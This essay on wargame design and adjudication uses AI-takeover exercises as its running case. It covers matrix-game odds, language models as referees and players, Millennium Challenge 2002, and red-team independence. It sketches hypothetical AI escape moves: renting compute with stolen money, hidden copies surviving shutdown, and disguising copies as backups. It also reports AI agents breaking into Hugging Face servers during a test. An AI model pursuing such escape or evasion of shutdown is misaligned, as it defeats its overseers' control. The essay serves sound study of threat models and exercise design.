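Matrix games suit subjects that have no reliable table of outcomes. A player announces an action, its intended effect and reasons it would work, and the other players give reasons it would not. In a common version, the referee decides which reasons are sound, and a dice roll then determines the outcome. The rules set the order of argument and the basic odds but leave the value of the arguments to judgement.

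Sepinsky thought the approach worked best with few players and on new topics whose parameters nobody knows. He also thought it suited games where openness matters, because everyone hears the debate. But he noted that it is harder to use with large groups, and that players leave out important details or submit moves that may not fit together, so the referee has to fill the gaps.

Suppose a move succeeds if two ordinary dice add up to 7 or more, which happens in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, or 58 per cent of the time. Each sound argument for the move adds one to the roll, and each sound argument against it subtracts one, so the referee can substantially change the odds by deciding which arguments are sound.

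In a game about AI takeover, Red's players want their system to rent computers with stolen money. They argue that the cloud company does not check small accounts, and that the system can open hundreds of them at once. Blue's players reply that the bank flags unusual payments and that the company requires proof of identity. If the referee accepts all four arguments, they cancel out and the chance of success stays at 58 per cent. Rejecting only Blue's two raises it to 83 per cent, and rejecting only Red's two lowers it to 28 per cent.

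Now suppose that the story needs four such successes in a row, with the same balance of arguments each time.

| Net arguments for the AI's move | Roll needed | Chance of one step | Chance of all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in favour | 5 or more | 83% | 48% |
| One in favour | 6 or more | 72% | 27% |
| None | 7 or more | 58% | 12% |
| One against | 8 or more | 42% | 3% |
| Two against | 9 or more | 28% | 0.6% |

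Takeover is about eighty times as likely in the top row as in the bottom one. A referee can therefore come close to choosing the ending just by deciding which arguments count, without changing a die roll or overriding a result. A referee who already finds takeover plausible will probably find Red's arguments more convincing, while one who finds it absurd will probably prefer Blue's, and either could explain every ruling in good faith.

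Counting arguments creates a further problem, because the same advantage can be counted twice. For example, "the system works faster than the bank's staff" and "the system works at night, when the staff are asleep" may describe one advantage. An argument's effect also depends on the dice. With two six-sided dice, the first net argument in favour raises the chance of success by 14 percentage points. With the 20-sided die in Epstein's exercise, a one-point modifier changes the chance by only 5 percentage points, and the rulebook capped the net modifier from arguments at three points either way.

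The number of rolls can matter as much as the arguments. If White splits each of the four steps into two rolls that must both succeed, each at 58 per cent, the chance of takeover falls from 12 per cent to about 1. If White lets Red retry each failed step once at the same odds, the chance rises to 47 per cent, almost the same as with two favourable arguments per step. The right choice depends on the threat model, because an AI system may get several attempts if its failures go unnoticed but only one if the first failure alerts everybody.

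The staff can limit bias by fixing the number of steps and retries before play, and by logging the arguments they reject as well as those they accept. A second referee could then score the same arguments independently. If the first referee's rulings give a 48 per cent chance of takeover and the second's give 12 per cent, the outcome depends heavily on the referee.

### Language models as referees

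A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can help a referee who must process hundreds of orders in two hours. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College got mixed results from educational games with strict rules and laborious adjudication. A few of its seminars then tried simpler exercises in which language models sped up the rulings.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested AI models across a whole wargame in November 2025, in an experiment named Frontlines of Rasputitsa. AI first ran a complete game with no human players. People then played alongside the AI, which explained rules, interpreted their intentions and helped with rulings. Finally, the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format and repeated the cooperative game. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI-only game had "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural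 failures". In the first cooperative game, the AI taught the rules well but applied them inaccurately. The structured rules brought a significant improvement.

*From Strategy to Code* gives no error rates, so the size of that improvement is unclear. The combination found in the AI-only game is still worrying for anyone testing a takeover scenario. Players will soon complain if a referee breaks the rules and tells a muddled story, but they may not notice that the system skipped a step if the story flows well.

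Epstein's study provides much firmer numbers on consistency. It uses an exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, submitted actions over six turns. Epstein had different referees rule again on 378 logged actions from nine games while keeping every die roll the same, so any change in outcome had to come from the ruling.

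In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

Epstein also asked the same models to rule on the same actions again. The figures show how many outcomes changed between runs.

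| Referee | Semi-rigid: model adjusts the rulebook's target | Free: model sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one company's model with the other's produced only about three percentage points more change than a rerun did, and nine games were too few to be sure of even that difference. The freedom the organisers gave the model therefore affected consistency more than their choice between the two models did.

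A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It changed 24 actions from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. Someone who compared only the totals to check whether the panel was too generous would have missed most of these changes.

Individual conclusions were less secure. The new generation of agents took up its predecessors' work in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. That result depended on just 15 rulings, and the count rose or fell each time Epstein reran a single model. By contrast, the players' adoption of a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It occurred in all nine games under every referee's first run, and one rerun lowered it to eight. A takeover scenario whose ending depends on one escape attempt is much more like the case with 15 rulings.

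The panel's results also show that a remedy designed for people may not work for models. Mouat's procedure uses disagreement as information, but the spread of the four models' estimates was almost unrelated to whether the panel's ruling differed from the rulebook's. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

These results measure stability, not accuracy, because the exercise had no correct answers. No human panel ruled on the same actions, so a human umpire might have been just as inconsistent. The players followed a script and could not respond when a result changed. Epstein belongs to the organisation that built the exercise, although the paper reports its failed predictions as well as its successful ones.

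A model may also give too much weight to how a player phrases a move. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 models as referees of a role-playing game and found that on average they waived about one required dice roll in ten. Plausible but irrelevant reasoning was the most effective way to sway them. This is a serious weakness in a matrix game, where players spend most of their time giving reasons. If the model refereeing the game also played one side, it might favour its own moves, because earlier research that Epstein cites found that models favour text they recognise as their own.

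### Language models as players

A model that plays a side needs goals and a character, and the organisers usually have to supply them. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which ChatGPT played Russia, and fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the design and the verdicts of the attachés and four outside Russia specialists.

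The game lasted five turns. The NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on each response, and the model then produced a single Russian decision. Its instructions weighted different Russian institutions and penalized escalation. A gamemaster looked for obvious errors but did not rewrite the model's moves.

The model put pressure on the players. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed, as some wanted to keep pushing and others feared a public defeat. They thought the mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure resembled real Russian behaviour.

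The specialists found the model too logical. It made no direct nuclear threats and took none of the disproportionate risks that they associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe says this was probably because models trained on large amounts of written text tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers, and because the organisers' penalty for escalation rewarded caution. If the penalty did have this effect, the model's restraint partly reflected the designers' assumption. Some participants also felt that the pressure increased whatever NATO did, which was a flaw because the model's role was to react to NATO's moves.

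The model also made factual errors. It justified a safety zone with a maritime convention that does not provide for such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A Latvian attaché caught the first mistake during play. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but better knowledge would not remove the effect of the penalty.

No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the trial cannot show whether the model was a better or worse opponent than people would have been. The assessors could only judge whether its behaviour seemed plausible.

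In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models play both sides in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They expected escalation because Kenneth Payne had reported the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. In the first version, the models set their own goals, and there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. They then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

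League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had attributed it to the models' training text, in which they think arguments for coercion greatly outnumber arguments for restraint. The trial cannot settle the dispute because it had only a few runs of each version and differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since his models had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves. Both explanations could also be true, because an instruction to win might bring out a tendency learned in training.

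Other results suggest caution about any single run. An experiment with 107 national security experts, published by the Hoover Institution, found that simulated teams could be more aggressive than human ones, though its models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide.

The wording of Red's objective is therefore part of a takeover exercise's threat model. If the organisers tell a model to seize control, the game may show which routes it would try and whether Blue could block them, but it cannot show that an AI system would choose to seize control without that instruction. Likewise, if they tell the model to avoid conflict, its good behaviour cannot show that it would behave well without being told to.

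### The case for using models

Despite these problems, organisers using models can change only one thing, such as Red's objective or the method of adjudication, and rerun the game with everything else the same. Human games rarely allow this. League and Dawson favour games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to test whether a finding is statistically significant. They point out that even a well-funded human game could not include all the experiments needed to account for differences between players, referees and rules.

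Epstein's main experiment, for example, produced 2,268 new rulings on old moves, each with the same die roll as the original. Few human experts would agree to judge the same 378 actions several times under different rules, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. The log recorded the reasoning behind every ruling, so Epstein could also count how many rulings each conclusion depended on. The organisers of a human game could do the same with equally good records.

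More runs reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of an assumption that all the runs share, such as a prompt in which the AI system never makes a serious mistake. Even a complete record may not fully explain the decisions in a run. In the George Mason trial, the model had to give a rationale for every decision, but it tended to describe what a move would accomplish instead of why it had rejected the alternatives. Wolfe recommends asking the model for alternatives before it commits to a move.

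Models may be most useful for finding the points where a small change would alter a scenario's ending. Suppose that in 500 runs the ending nearly always depends on whether a cloud company answers a warning within a day. The organisers would not learn how quickly a real company would answer, but they would learn which role most needs a human player who has done the job.

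## What happens when the referees overrule the opposing side?

Recruiting a player with real experience of the role adds little to a wargame if the control staff can overrule that player's decisions. The US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest joint experiment it had ever run. Within minutes of launching its first attack, Red, the opposing side, had crippled the fleet of Blue, the American side. Control staff restored most of the ships and within days were also giving Red its orders, and Blue went on to win.

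Red's commander, the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, set out his objections in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, and the National Security Archive at George Washington University has put that part online. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, because Zenko thought that earlier accounts relied too heavily on Van Riper's. The two sides agree about much of what happened but disagree about whether the purpose of the experiment justified it.

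### The 21 missiles of Unified Vision 2001

Van Riper already had reason to distrust the control staff. A year earlier he had played a landlocked regional power in another exercise, Unified Vision 2001. It was run by the same organisation, U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the armed services to fight together. Red had 21 ballistic missiles deep underground. At a crucial point, the control staff told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all of them, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. According to Zenko, the staff assumed that future American radar and sensors would be able to find such targets.

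An exercise about the future has to assume something about future equipment, but assuming that better sensors will exist does not settle what they would find on a given day against an enemy who is hiding. Suppose a new sensor detects each buried missile nine times out of ten, and each search is independent. The chance of finding all 21 is 0.9^21, or about 11 per cent. For an even chance, the sensor would have to detect each one about 97 per cent of the time. The staff could have fixed a detection rate in advance, let Blue choose where to look and let Red try decoys. Instead they assumed that Blue had the ability it most needed to demonstrate.

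The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas. Van Riper complained that this was untrue, and received a promise that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". By then the command was already using the findings to develop the main concept that it tested the following summer, as Myers (2002), one of its analysts, describes in *Millennium Challenge 2002*.

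### What the command wanted to test

Congress had ordered the experiment to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. It took two years to prepare and involved 13,500 people, some in live exercises at nine training sites and others working through 42 linked computer models. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue commander controlled the south of a country resembling Iran or Iraq, along with several disputed islands and a stock of chemical weapons. Van Riper played the commander, with a team of 90. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the US Army.

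In the hypothesis Myers sets out, a permanent joint headquarters would draw on "operational net assessment", a shared analysis of the enemy's political, economic and military systems. It would then carry out "effects-based operations", which aim to change what enemy leaders are willing and able to do and rely less on destroying their forces. These advantages should let the American force of 2007 win quickly against "a determined 2007 enemy". The command could test that claim only if the opposing side was free to fight as a determined enemy would.

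General Buck Kernan, who led the command, seemed to accept this. "This is free play," he told reporters on 18 July. "The OPFOR [the opposing force, Red] has the ability to win here." According to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official announcement, the Defense Department and Congress would use the results to judge progress in transforming the military.

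The two sides started on unequal terms. Van Riper's staff had to supply detailed evidence for every capability they wanted, while Blue had weapons the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper thought the simulation was too crude for most of these differences to matter, but he warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success at missile defence.

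The control staff also refused to let Van Riper lay mines or fire on American ships as they approached, because Blue could not revise its orders before play began. Blue's carrier group therefore started the game inside the Gulf. Red lost the chance to keep it out, but now had its most valuable targets within range.

### Red's first strike

Van Riper reasoned from what his character could see. Blue had moved major forces into the Gulf, rejected two attempts to open talks and issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. The Bush administration had also recently announced a policy of pre-emptive strikes against threats. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, and wrote that he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

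He expected Blue to intercept phone and radio traffic, so couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and airfield towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July he held a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July had already noted Red training that seemed designed for near-simultaneous air and surface attacks on an important American ship. Blue missed the significance of this warning, and later arguments about the simulation do not account for that failure.

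Early on 27 July a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait, and Red attacked. Missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences, while speedboats loaded with explosives headed for the ships. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in five or perhaps ten minutes.

The speedboats are now the most famous part of the story, but Van Riper wrote in his report that Red's small boats, fishing fleet, pirates and mini-submarines had "minimal effects". At a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a reporter said Van Riper had attributed most of the naval losses to cruise missiles. The long-running argument over whether speedboats could sink an aircraft carrier therefore concerns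 only a small part of the attack.

### How many ships did Red sink?

Zenko counts 19 ships, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a Washington Post article about the declassified report. The Guardian put the number at 16 in a 2002 story, which a reader quotes below Fabius Maximus' blog post about the exercise, *Recommended reading* (2008).

A ship-by-ship table in Van Riper's report suggests how such figures could differ. It separates ships that Red destroyed from ships that Red put out of action. It also compares the control staff's ruling with the judgement of a retired Navy officer who had thirty years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a group that teaches damage control. Writers who say "sunk" may be including ships that were still afloat but could no longer fight. Jones had obtained the report, so 19 is probably the better figure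 for the ships that Red knocked out.

The officer later had to revise his judgement because the linked simulations had a flaw that stopped one type of Blue missile from shooting down air-launched missiles. He removed every hit by those air-launched missiles, which saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam. If his original count was 19, the corrected count was 18.

The control staff ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They listed as fully operational other ships that the officer had put out of action. According to Van Riper, the staff had based their numbers on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue the exercise. He puts the phrase in quotation marks without naming a speaker, so it is weak evidence of what the staff were thinking. But Kernan gave Zenko much the same reason for telling them to refloat the fleet: "I had to do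 the forcible entry piece," meaning the landings by live troops.

The lesson is much the same whether Red knocked out 16 ships or 19, because both figures are estimates of the damage Red's attack did. The figure of four instead reflects how much damage the exercise could take and still keep to its schedule.

### From refloated ships to a script

Free play could have continued after the fleet was restored. Bell's team applied what it had learned and fended off Red's later attacks, which is a reasonable use of a second round. But the control staff then began deciding what Red would do.

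Red's chief of staff, George Utter, turned Van Riper's orders into moves in the simulation. Utter was a retired Army colonel who worked full-time for Joint Forces Command under Brigadier General Jim Smith, the exercise director. In an Army Times story that Fabius Maximus reproduces at length, Van Riper described finding out on 29 July that Utter had assembled Red's staff and was giving them instructions from Smith that differed from Van Riper's. The official reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for the landings, meaning that Red's defences were still too strong for Blue to land on time.

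According to messages that Van Riper copied into his report, the staff solved this problem by planning for Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes from Blue. If that did not work, the staff would turn off the surviving units in a second phase. According to Zenko, they also forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports. Van Riper stepped down after six days and stayed on as an adviser. He told the Army Times that he had quit to spare Utter a moral dilemma.

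Van Riper's report covers many such rulings and gives his estimate of how much each would affect the command's ability to assess its concepts. Some of the most important rulings follow.

| Date | Ruling | Reason given at the time | Effect, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | Red may not attack Blue's forces as they arrive | Blue could not revise its orders in time | Moderate |
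| 27 July | Terrorists allied with Red may not shoot down a transport aircraft | The computer handling Blue's deployment was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
| 28–29 July | New rules for fighting at night | Blue had too few staff for a full night shift | Minimal |
| 29 July | The exercise director instructs Red's staff directly | Blue had not "set conditions" for its landings | Very significant |
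| 29 July | Red may not use chemical weapons | It did not fit the enemy commander's character | Significant |
| 5 August | Red surrenders two of four islands | Blue lacked the forces to attack all four | Moderate |
| 5–9 August | Staff script the enemy commander's location each day | Blue's sensors could not find him | Very significant |

Later accounts give the night rules more attention than Van Riper thought they deserved. The staff first barred Red from starting major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. They revised the rule on 28 July and again about ten hours later, and the last version let Blue, but not Red, start fights on land at night. Zenko describes the night restriction as applying equally to both sides, which was not true of that version. Jones mentions the inequality but not that it applied only at night. Van Riper thought the changes had confused people and sometimes helped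 Blue, but he did not think they had damaged the experiment much.

The refusal to allow chemical weapons mattered more, and the reasons given for it kept changing. Van Riper announced on 29 July that he would use the nerve agent sarin the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. Smith replied that this was out of character, although the command's own profile described the character as willing to do it. When Utter asked again on 1 August, the staff said that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September, Kernan told reporters that the transport aircraft had been available for only 36 hours and could not wait for the chemicals to clear. All three reasons could be true, and Kernan's is a good one. But if his was the real reason, the staff could have given it in July and recorded that a chemical attack would have delayed the landing.

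The surrender of the two islands is harder to judge. Van Riper considered three explanations for Blue's shortage of forces. The designers might have made Red too strong from the start, the net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its strength, or the simulation might have let too many of Red's troops survive. Only the second would be evidence against the command's ideas, and the third would have justified reducing Red's forces. The staff gave up the chance to find out which explanation was right when they scripted a surrender.

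Scripting also created apparent evidence in Blue's favour. On 1 August Bell cited a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign of how useful the net assessment was. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from a cell within the control staff, and someone later "reverse-engineered" a link to the assessment's database. Blue also could not find Van Riper's character, so the control staff supplied his location every day until special forces reached him, as planned, on 9 August.

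U.S. Joint Forces Command eventually conceded the main point in its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The opening summary calls the experiment "a major milestone", but Zenko found an admission elsewhere in the 752 pages that Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". The public had to wait about ten years to read this. In the meantime, Myers told readers of a military journal that the experiment had included "an aggressive and asymmetric opposing force", and mentioned neither the lost fleet nor the scripting.

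### The command's defence

Kernan had a serious case, starting with the schedule. Real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California and off the coast of San Diego. The services needed their aircraft and ships for operations in Afghanistan and elsewhere, so the command had the C-17 transports for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole exercise. According to the U.S. Naval Institute column *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the game would have stopped immediately if the losses had stood. The column also mentions the ships restored in Japan's Midway game. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical post on the blog Naval Gazing, adds that early defeats and resets are common in large exercises. These exercises are meant to teach and test, so it makes sense to learn from a surprise and carry on.

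This explains why the landings had to take place, but not why they had to succeed. The staff could have recorded a victory for Red, ended that game and started a second with a fresh fleet, and the troops would still have landed on the same day and had the same training. The 36-hour window also cannot explain everything that followed. Blue's transports flew on the night of 30 July, so the window had probably closed well before the scripted surrenders of 5 August, although the mid-August deadline for the whole experiment was still approaching.

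Kernan also argued that Red had won through errors in the simulation. The live ships had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast, and the computers moved the simulated fleet to match them. This suddenly put ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon close to Red's shore. "We didn't mean to do it," Kernan said. The ships' simulated defences had also started attacking civilian traffic, so the staff had switched them off.

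If he was right, Red's victory is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. The officer's recalculation does not answer this objection, because he corrected for air-launched missiles but not for the ships' position or whether their defences were on. But Naval Gazing, which is otherwise hostile to Van Riper, notes that the command's final report does not give the ships' position as the cause of the loss. The staff could have run the attack again with the ships at their usual distance and the defences working, then accepted the outcome. Kernan told the same reporters that he would prefer to run such experiments by stopping, resetting and repeating an event.

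A harsher version of this argument is that Van Riper cheated. Naval Gazing reports the naval analyst Stuart Slade's claim that he invented the forces he used, and that some of the boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. When a reader made similar accusations on the blog Fabius Maximus, the blogger asked for documents, but none appear there. The claim also fits badly with Van Riper's account that he had to justify each capability beforehand, though that account is his own.

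The command's best defence is that much of the experiment did not depend on Red. The experiment covered 11 concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives. For example, Blue's commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders for all but about 15 minutes while flying from Virginia to a command ship off California. Scripting the enemy does not invalidate that result, but it does invalidate a claim that Blue's methods would defeat a determined enemy, which was the central hypothesis.

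The command was more cautious about this than its critics suggest. Zenko writes that officials emphasised to the press that the experiment had validated every major concept. But Kernan said in September that effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two concepts whose benefits Van Riper had failed to see, were not ready. He said this more because tools and details were missing than because Red had won. Van Riper allowed that the event might have been useful as training. The command could have defended it as a rehearsal of new procedures that left open the question about a determined enemy.

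Some participants learned from the first result anyway. Bell called the experience a "watershed" in the use of red teams and estimates that he later set up at least 20 of them.

### What makes a red team independent

Kernan said at the September briefing that future experiments would need "very professional, very detailed" red teaming. He had already chosen a capable opponent in Van Riper, whom he described to Zenko as a "devious sort of guy". Zenko calls Van Riper's group a red team because it had to challenge the command's ideas as well as play the enemy. Van Riper's skill did little to protect him once the command disliked the results, because of how the command had set up his team.

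A sponsor can reasonably choose the leader of a red team, but should not employ the people who carry out that leader's orders. Utter could not follow Van Riper without defying his boss. Van Riper's own position may also have been insecure. A commenter on Fabius Maximus, writing as a former member of the command's experimentation staff, says that a senior officer had tried to end Van Riper's contract after he criticised an earlier experiment. This recollection is unverified, but it illustrates the danger of letting a sponsor dismiss its critics. The team's members need an employer with no stake in the plan and a term that lasts until they have delivered their findings.

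How much the team may know depends on its task. A player on the opposing side should know only what that side could realistically find out. Van Riper's computers filtered out the true positions of Blue's forces, and he hid some of his own intentions from the former ambassador who played his country's leader. A red team that reviews a written plan, however, needs access to all the assumptions, data and models behind it.

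The practical limits of an exercise are a separate matter, and Millennium Challenge handled them badly. Kernan said that Van Riper did not want more information and so did not know about limits such as the availability of aircraft. In the same briefing, Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". An opponent who works out the timetable can exploit it without outwitting the other side. Before play, the staff should give both sides the same list of artificial limits and say which ones players may not exploit.

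Somebody must be able to overrule the team, because real troops may be in danger or a model may be plainly wrong. In Millennium Challenge, this power belonged to people who needed Blue to continue. Van Riper writes that after 29 July the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor set the main conditions on the battlefield. On 3 August the mentor also took control of where Red's chemical weapons were. The power would be better held by someone outside both teams and the sponsor's chain of command. That person would log each original result beside the ruling that replaced it, so that readers could see both the officer's estimate of the losses and the ruling of four losses.

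Making the opposing team independent also does little good if the sponsor controls whether anyone hears its dissent. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and received no reply. He had emailed colleagues about his concerns because he feared that the command would again use his name to endorse a concept that had failed, and someone leaked the email to the Army Times. Jones requested the report in 2013, and five agencies reviewed it over eleven years before releasing part of it, as the National Security Archive (2024) recounts. Kernan said in 2002 that Van Riper had classified it himself, but Van Riper told Jones that officials could have released the current version the next day.

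The former staff member on Fabius Maximus says that analysts transcribed nearly every word of the senior mentors' daily discussions, from which the command excluded Van Riper, but recorded far less of Red's planning. If so, the evidence favoured Blue's point of view before anyone started writing the final report. A sponsor can prevent this by recording both sides equally and printing the red team's findings, in the team's own words, in the same document as the official ones. Secret details can go in an annex.

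A red team may not be neutral. Zenko notes that Van Riper already thought the command's concepts were dangerous and set out to expose their shortcomings. That probably made him a better opponent, but it also gave him a reason to exploit any flaw in the simulation. The log should therefore include the red team's requests and disputed moves as well as the rulings against it.

### Which side needs the independent team?

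Joint Forces Command wanted Blue's ideas to succeed, so Red needed protection from the control staff. In a takeover scenario, the humans usually need that protection instead. The AI system plays Red and has to win for the story to work, so the author is more likely to interfere with the decisions of the people trying to stop it. An independent team should therefore play the humans, or the AI system if the scenario is meant to be reassuring.

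Most of the control staff's methods in 2002 have counterparts in both kinds of story.

| What the control staff did in 2002 | In a story where the AI must win | In a story where humans must win |
|---|---|---|
| Restored the ships that Blue needed | One hidden copy survives every shutdown | One forgotten safeguard works every time |
| Had Red expose its air defences | Engineers see the alarm and leave the system running | The AI system tries to escape while everyone is watching |
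| Scripted a surrender on two islands | Governments give in before trying a shutdown | The AI system gives up after one failure |
| Supplied the enemy commander's location | The AI system happens to contact the one employee who will help | Investigators happen to search the right data centre |

Any of these events could occur, but an independent human team would decide some of them instead of the author. In the invented game about the disguised backups, for example, an author might write that the security staff leave the agents running because of the product launch. With an independent team, the author could still set the launch date and the consequences of missing it, but the players would decide whether to accept those consequences.

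In Unified Vision, the control staff assumed that future sensors would find all 21 missiles, wherever they were. A scenario author who writes that a sufficiently advanced AI system would find some way past the company's audit makes a similar ruling. The ruling may be a fair forecast of what such systems will be able to do, but the author has to specify the ability before play, including how often it fails, so that the human team can plan against it.

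Independent human players could also make the AI's task too hard. People invited to a game about AI takeover know that an AI system will probably try something, much as Van Riper could work out when Blue's troops would arrive. They might shut everything down over an odd bill that a real company would ignore for weeks. False alarms, limited budgets and some games in which the AI system behaves well would make them less suspicious. Someone other than the author should set these conditions before play, because an author who adds them after the humans have won is overruling the players, as the staff overruled Red when they told it to turn off its air defences.

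Some AI sponsors are more directly like Joint Forces Command. A company that runs a game to show that its safeguards work wants Blue to win, so Red needs to be free to choose its own moves. Red's players, including whoever enters their moves into the simulation, should therefore work for somebody else.

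## What can be learned from a game after it ends?

People can draw a false lesson from a game even when its players are independent and its referee is fair, because they have to interpret its events afterwards. Some events reflect the problem under study, while others result only from luck or the game's design. Telling them apart takes longer than most sponsors expect and requires records that staff have to start keeping before anyone knows the result.

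### From a record to a finding

In the first section's invented game, Blue ordered an audit of its network traffic but left its AI agents running because of a product launch. An analyst could learn from the written order what Blue did, but not why. Weuve and colleagues cite an estimate by Stephen Downes-Martin that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless the staff capture it immediately. The best time to ask players for their reasons is when they submit an order. After they have seen the audit succeed, they may remember being more confident in it than they were.

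The debrief adds further information, but a hot wash, the discussion held right after play, can easily become a collection of opinions and feelings. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a more disciplined procedure, which its working group of experienced wargamers used on itself. People propose answers, sort them into clusters without speaking, and only then debate what the clusters mean. The silence makes it harder for one confident person to set the agenda.

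The analyst then looks for defects in the simulation that corrupt its causes and effects. Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls these "game artifacts" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). An umpire creates one by reading the wrong table, and players create them because they know they are in a game. Players tend to take more risks than real commanders, because nobody will die and they don't need to save anything for after the last move. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who kept his radars off in a computer training game until the program changed from two-minute turns to 30-second ones. He knew the change meant missiles were coming. Anyone who looked only at his results might have credited his tactics. In a takeover exercise, Red's players might likewise gamble everything on the final turn, even though a real AI system would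 have no reason to think time was running out.

Rubel borrows the next step from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who studied campaigns by establishing the facts, tracing effects to their causes and then judging the means commanders used. In a wargame, the causes are players' decisions and umpires' rulings, so the analyst can ask which decision or ruling each proposed conclusion rests on. The invented game might produce these three conclusions.

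| Proposed conclusion | What it rests on | What the analyst can report |
|---|---|---|
| Audits stop AI systems from escaping | One die roll, under a rule that gave the transfer one chance in three | Nothing about audits, because the rule assumed the answer |
| A launch deadline can stop staff from switching off suspect agents | A decision by Blue's players, who gave the launch as their reason | A possible weakness to check against real shutdown procedures |
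| AI systems will disguise their copies as backups | A decision by Red's players | A tactic worth defending against, with no evidence that an AI system would choose it |

Weuve and colleagues say that games produce "issues raised, not lessons learned". They consider it a failure of analysis to announce that a game "validated the concept". If White allowed a move without scrutiny and nobody documented the ruling, an analyst who does not know about it will credit the result to the player. An undocumented design causes the same error on a larger scale.

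The report should also give the views of players who disagree with its conclusions, with their reasons. Some reports present claims as the players' findings when those claims never came out of play. According to Downes-Martin and colleagues, sponsors rarely read a full game report and prefer the hot-wash briefing, which the group calls analytically invalid. Officials in effect suppressed Van Riper's report for 22 years, but dissent may also go unread because it is in an annex, so the briefing should include it too.

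### When a game yields valid knowledge

Rubel considers knowledge valid if it matches the world closely enough to help people solve problems. He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". It can point to possibilities and likely causal links, but someone still has to judge whether they hold outside the game.

He bases this on John Hanley's ranking of problems by what people do not know about them. If the only unknown is a submarine's location, statistics can guide the search. If the outcome depends on an opponent's choices, the analyst needs some theory of those choices. In the hardest problems, people do not know enough to say which factors matter. Hanley thought wargames suited these problems because a loosely structured tool can cope with a loosely structured problem. AI takeover surely belongs in this group, and a game about it will produce knowledge that is just as loose.

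Rubel gives more weight to games with rigid adjudication. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to the reasons for it. Under free adjudication, the staff may decide that a certain situation has to arise by a certain move, then work out which battles must have led to it. Players may still discover a flaw in their plan, but Rubel says nobody can use such a game to see "who would win".

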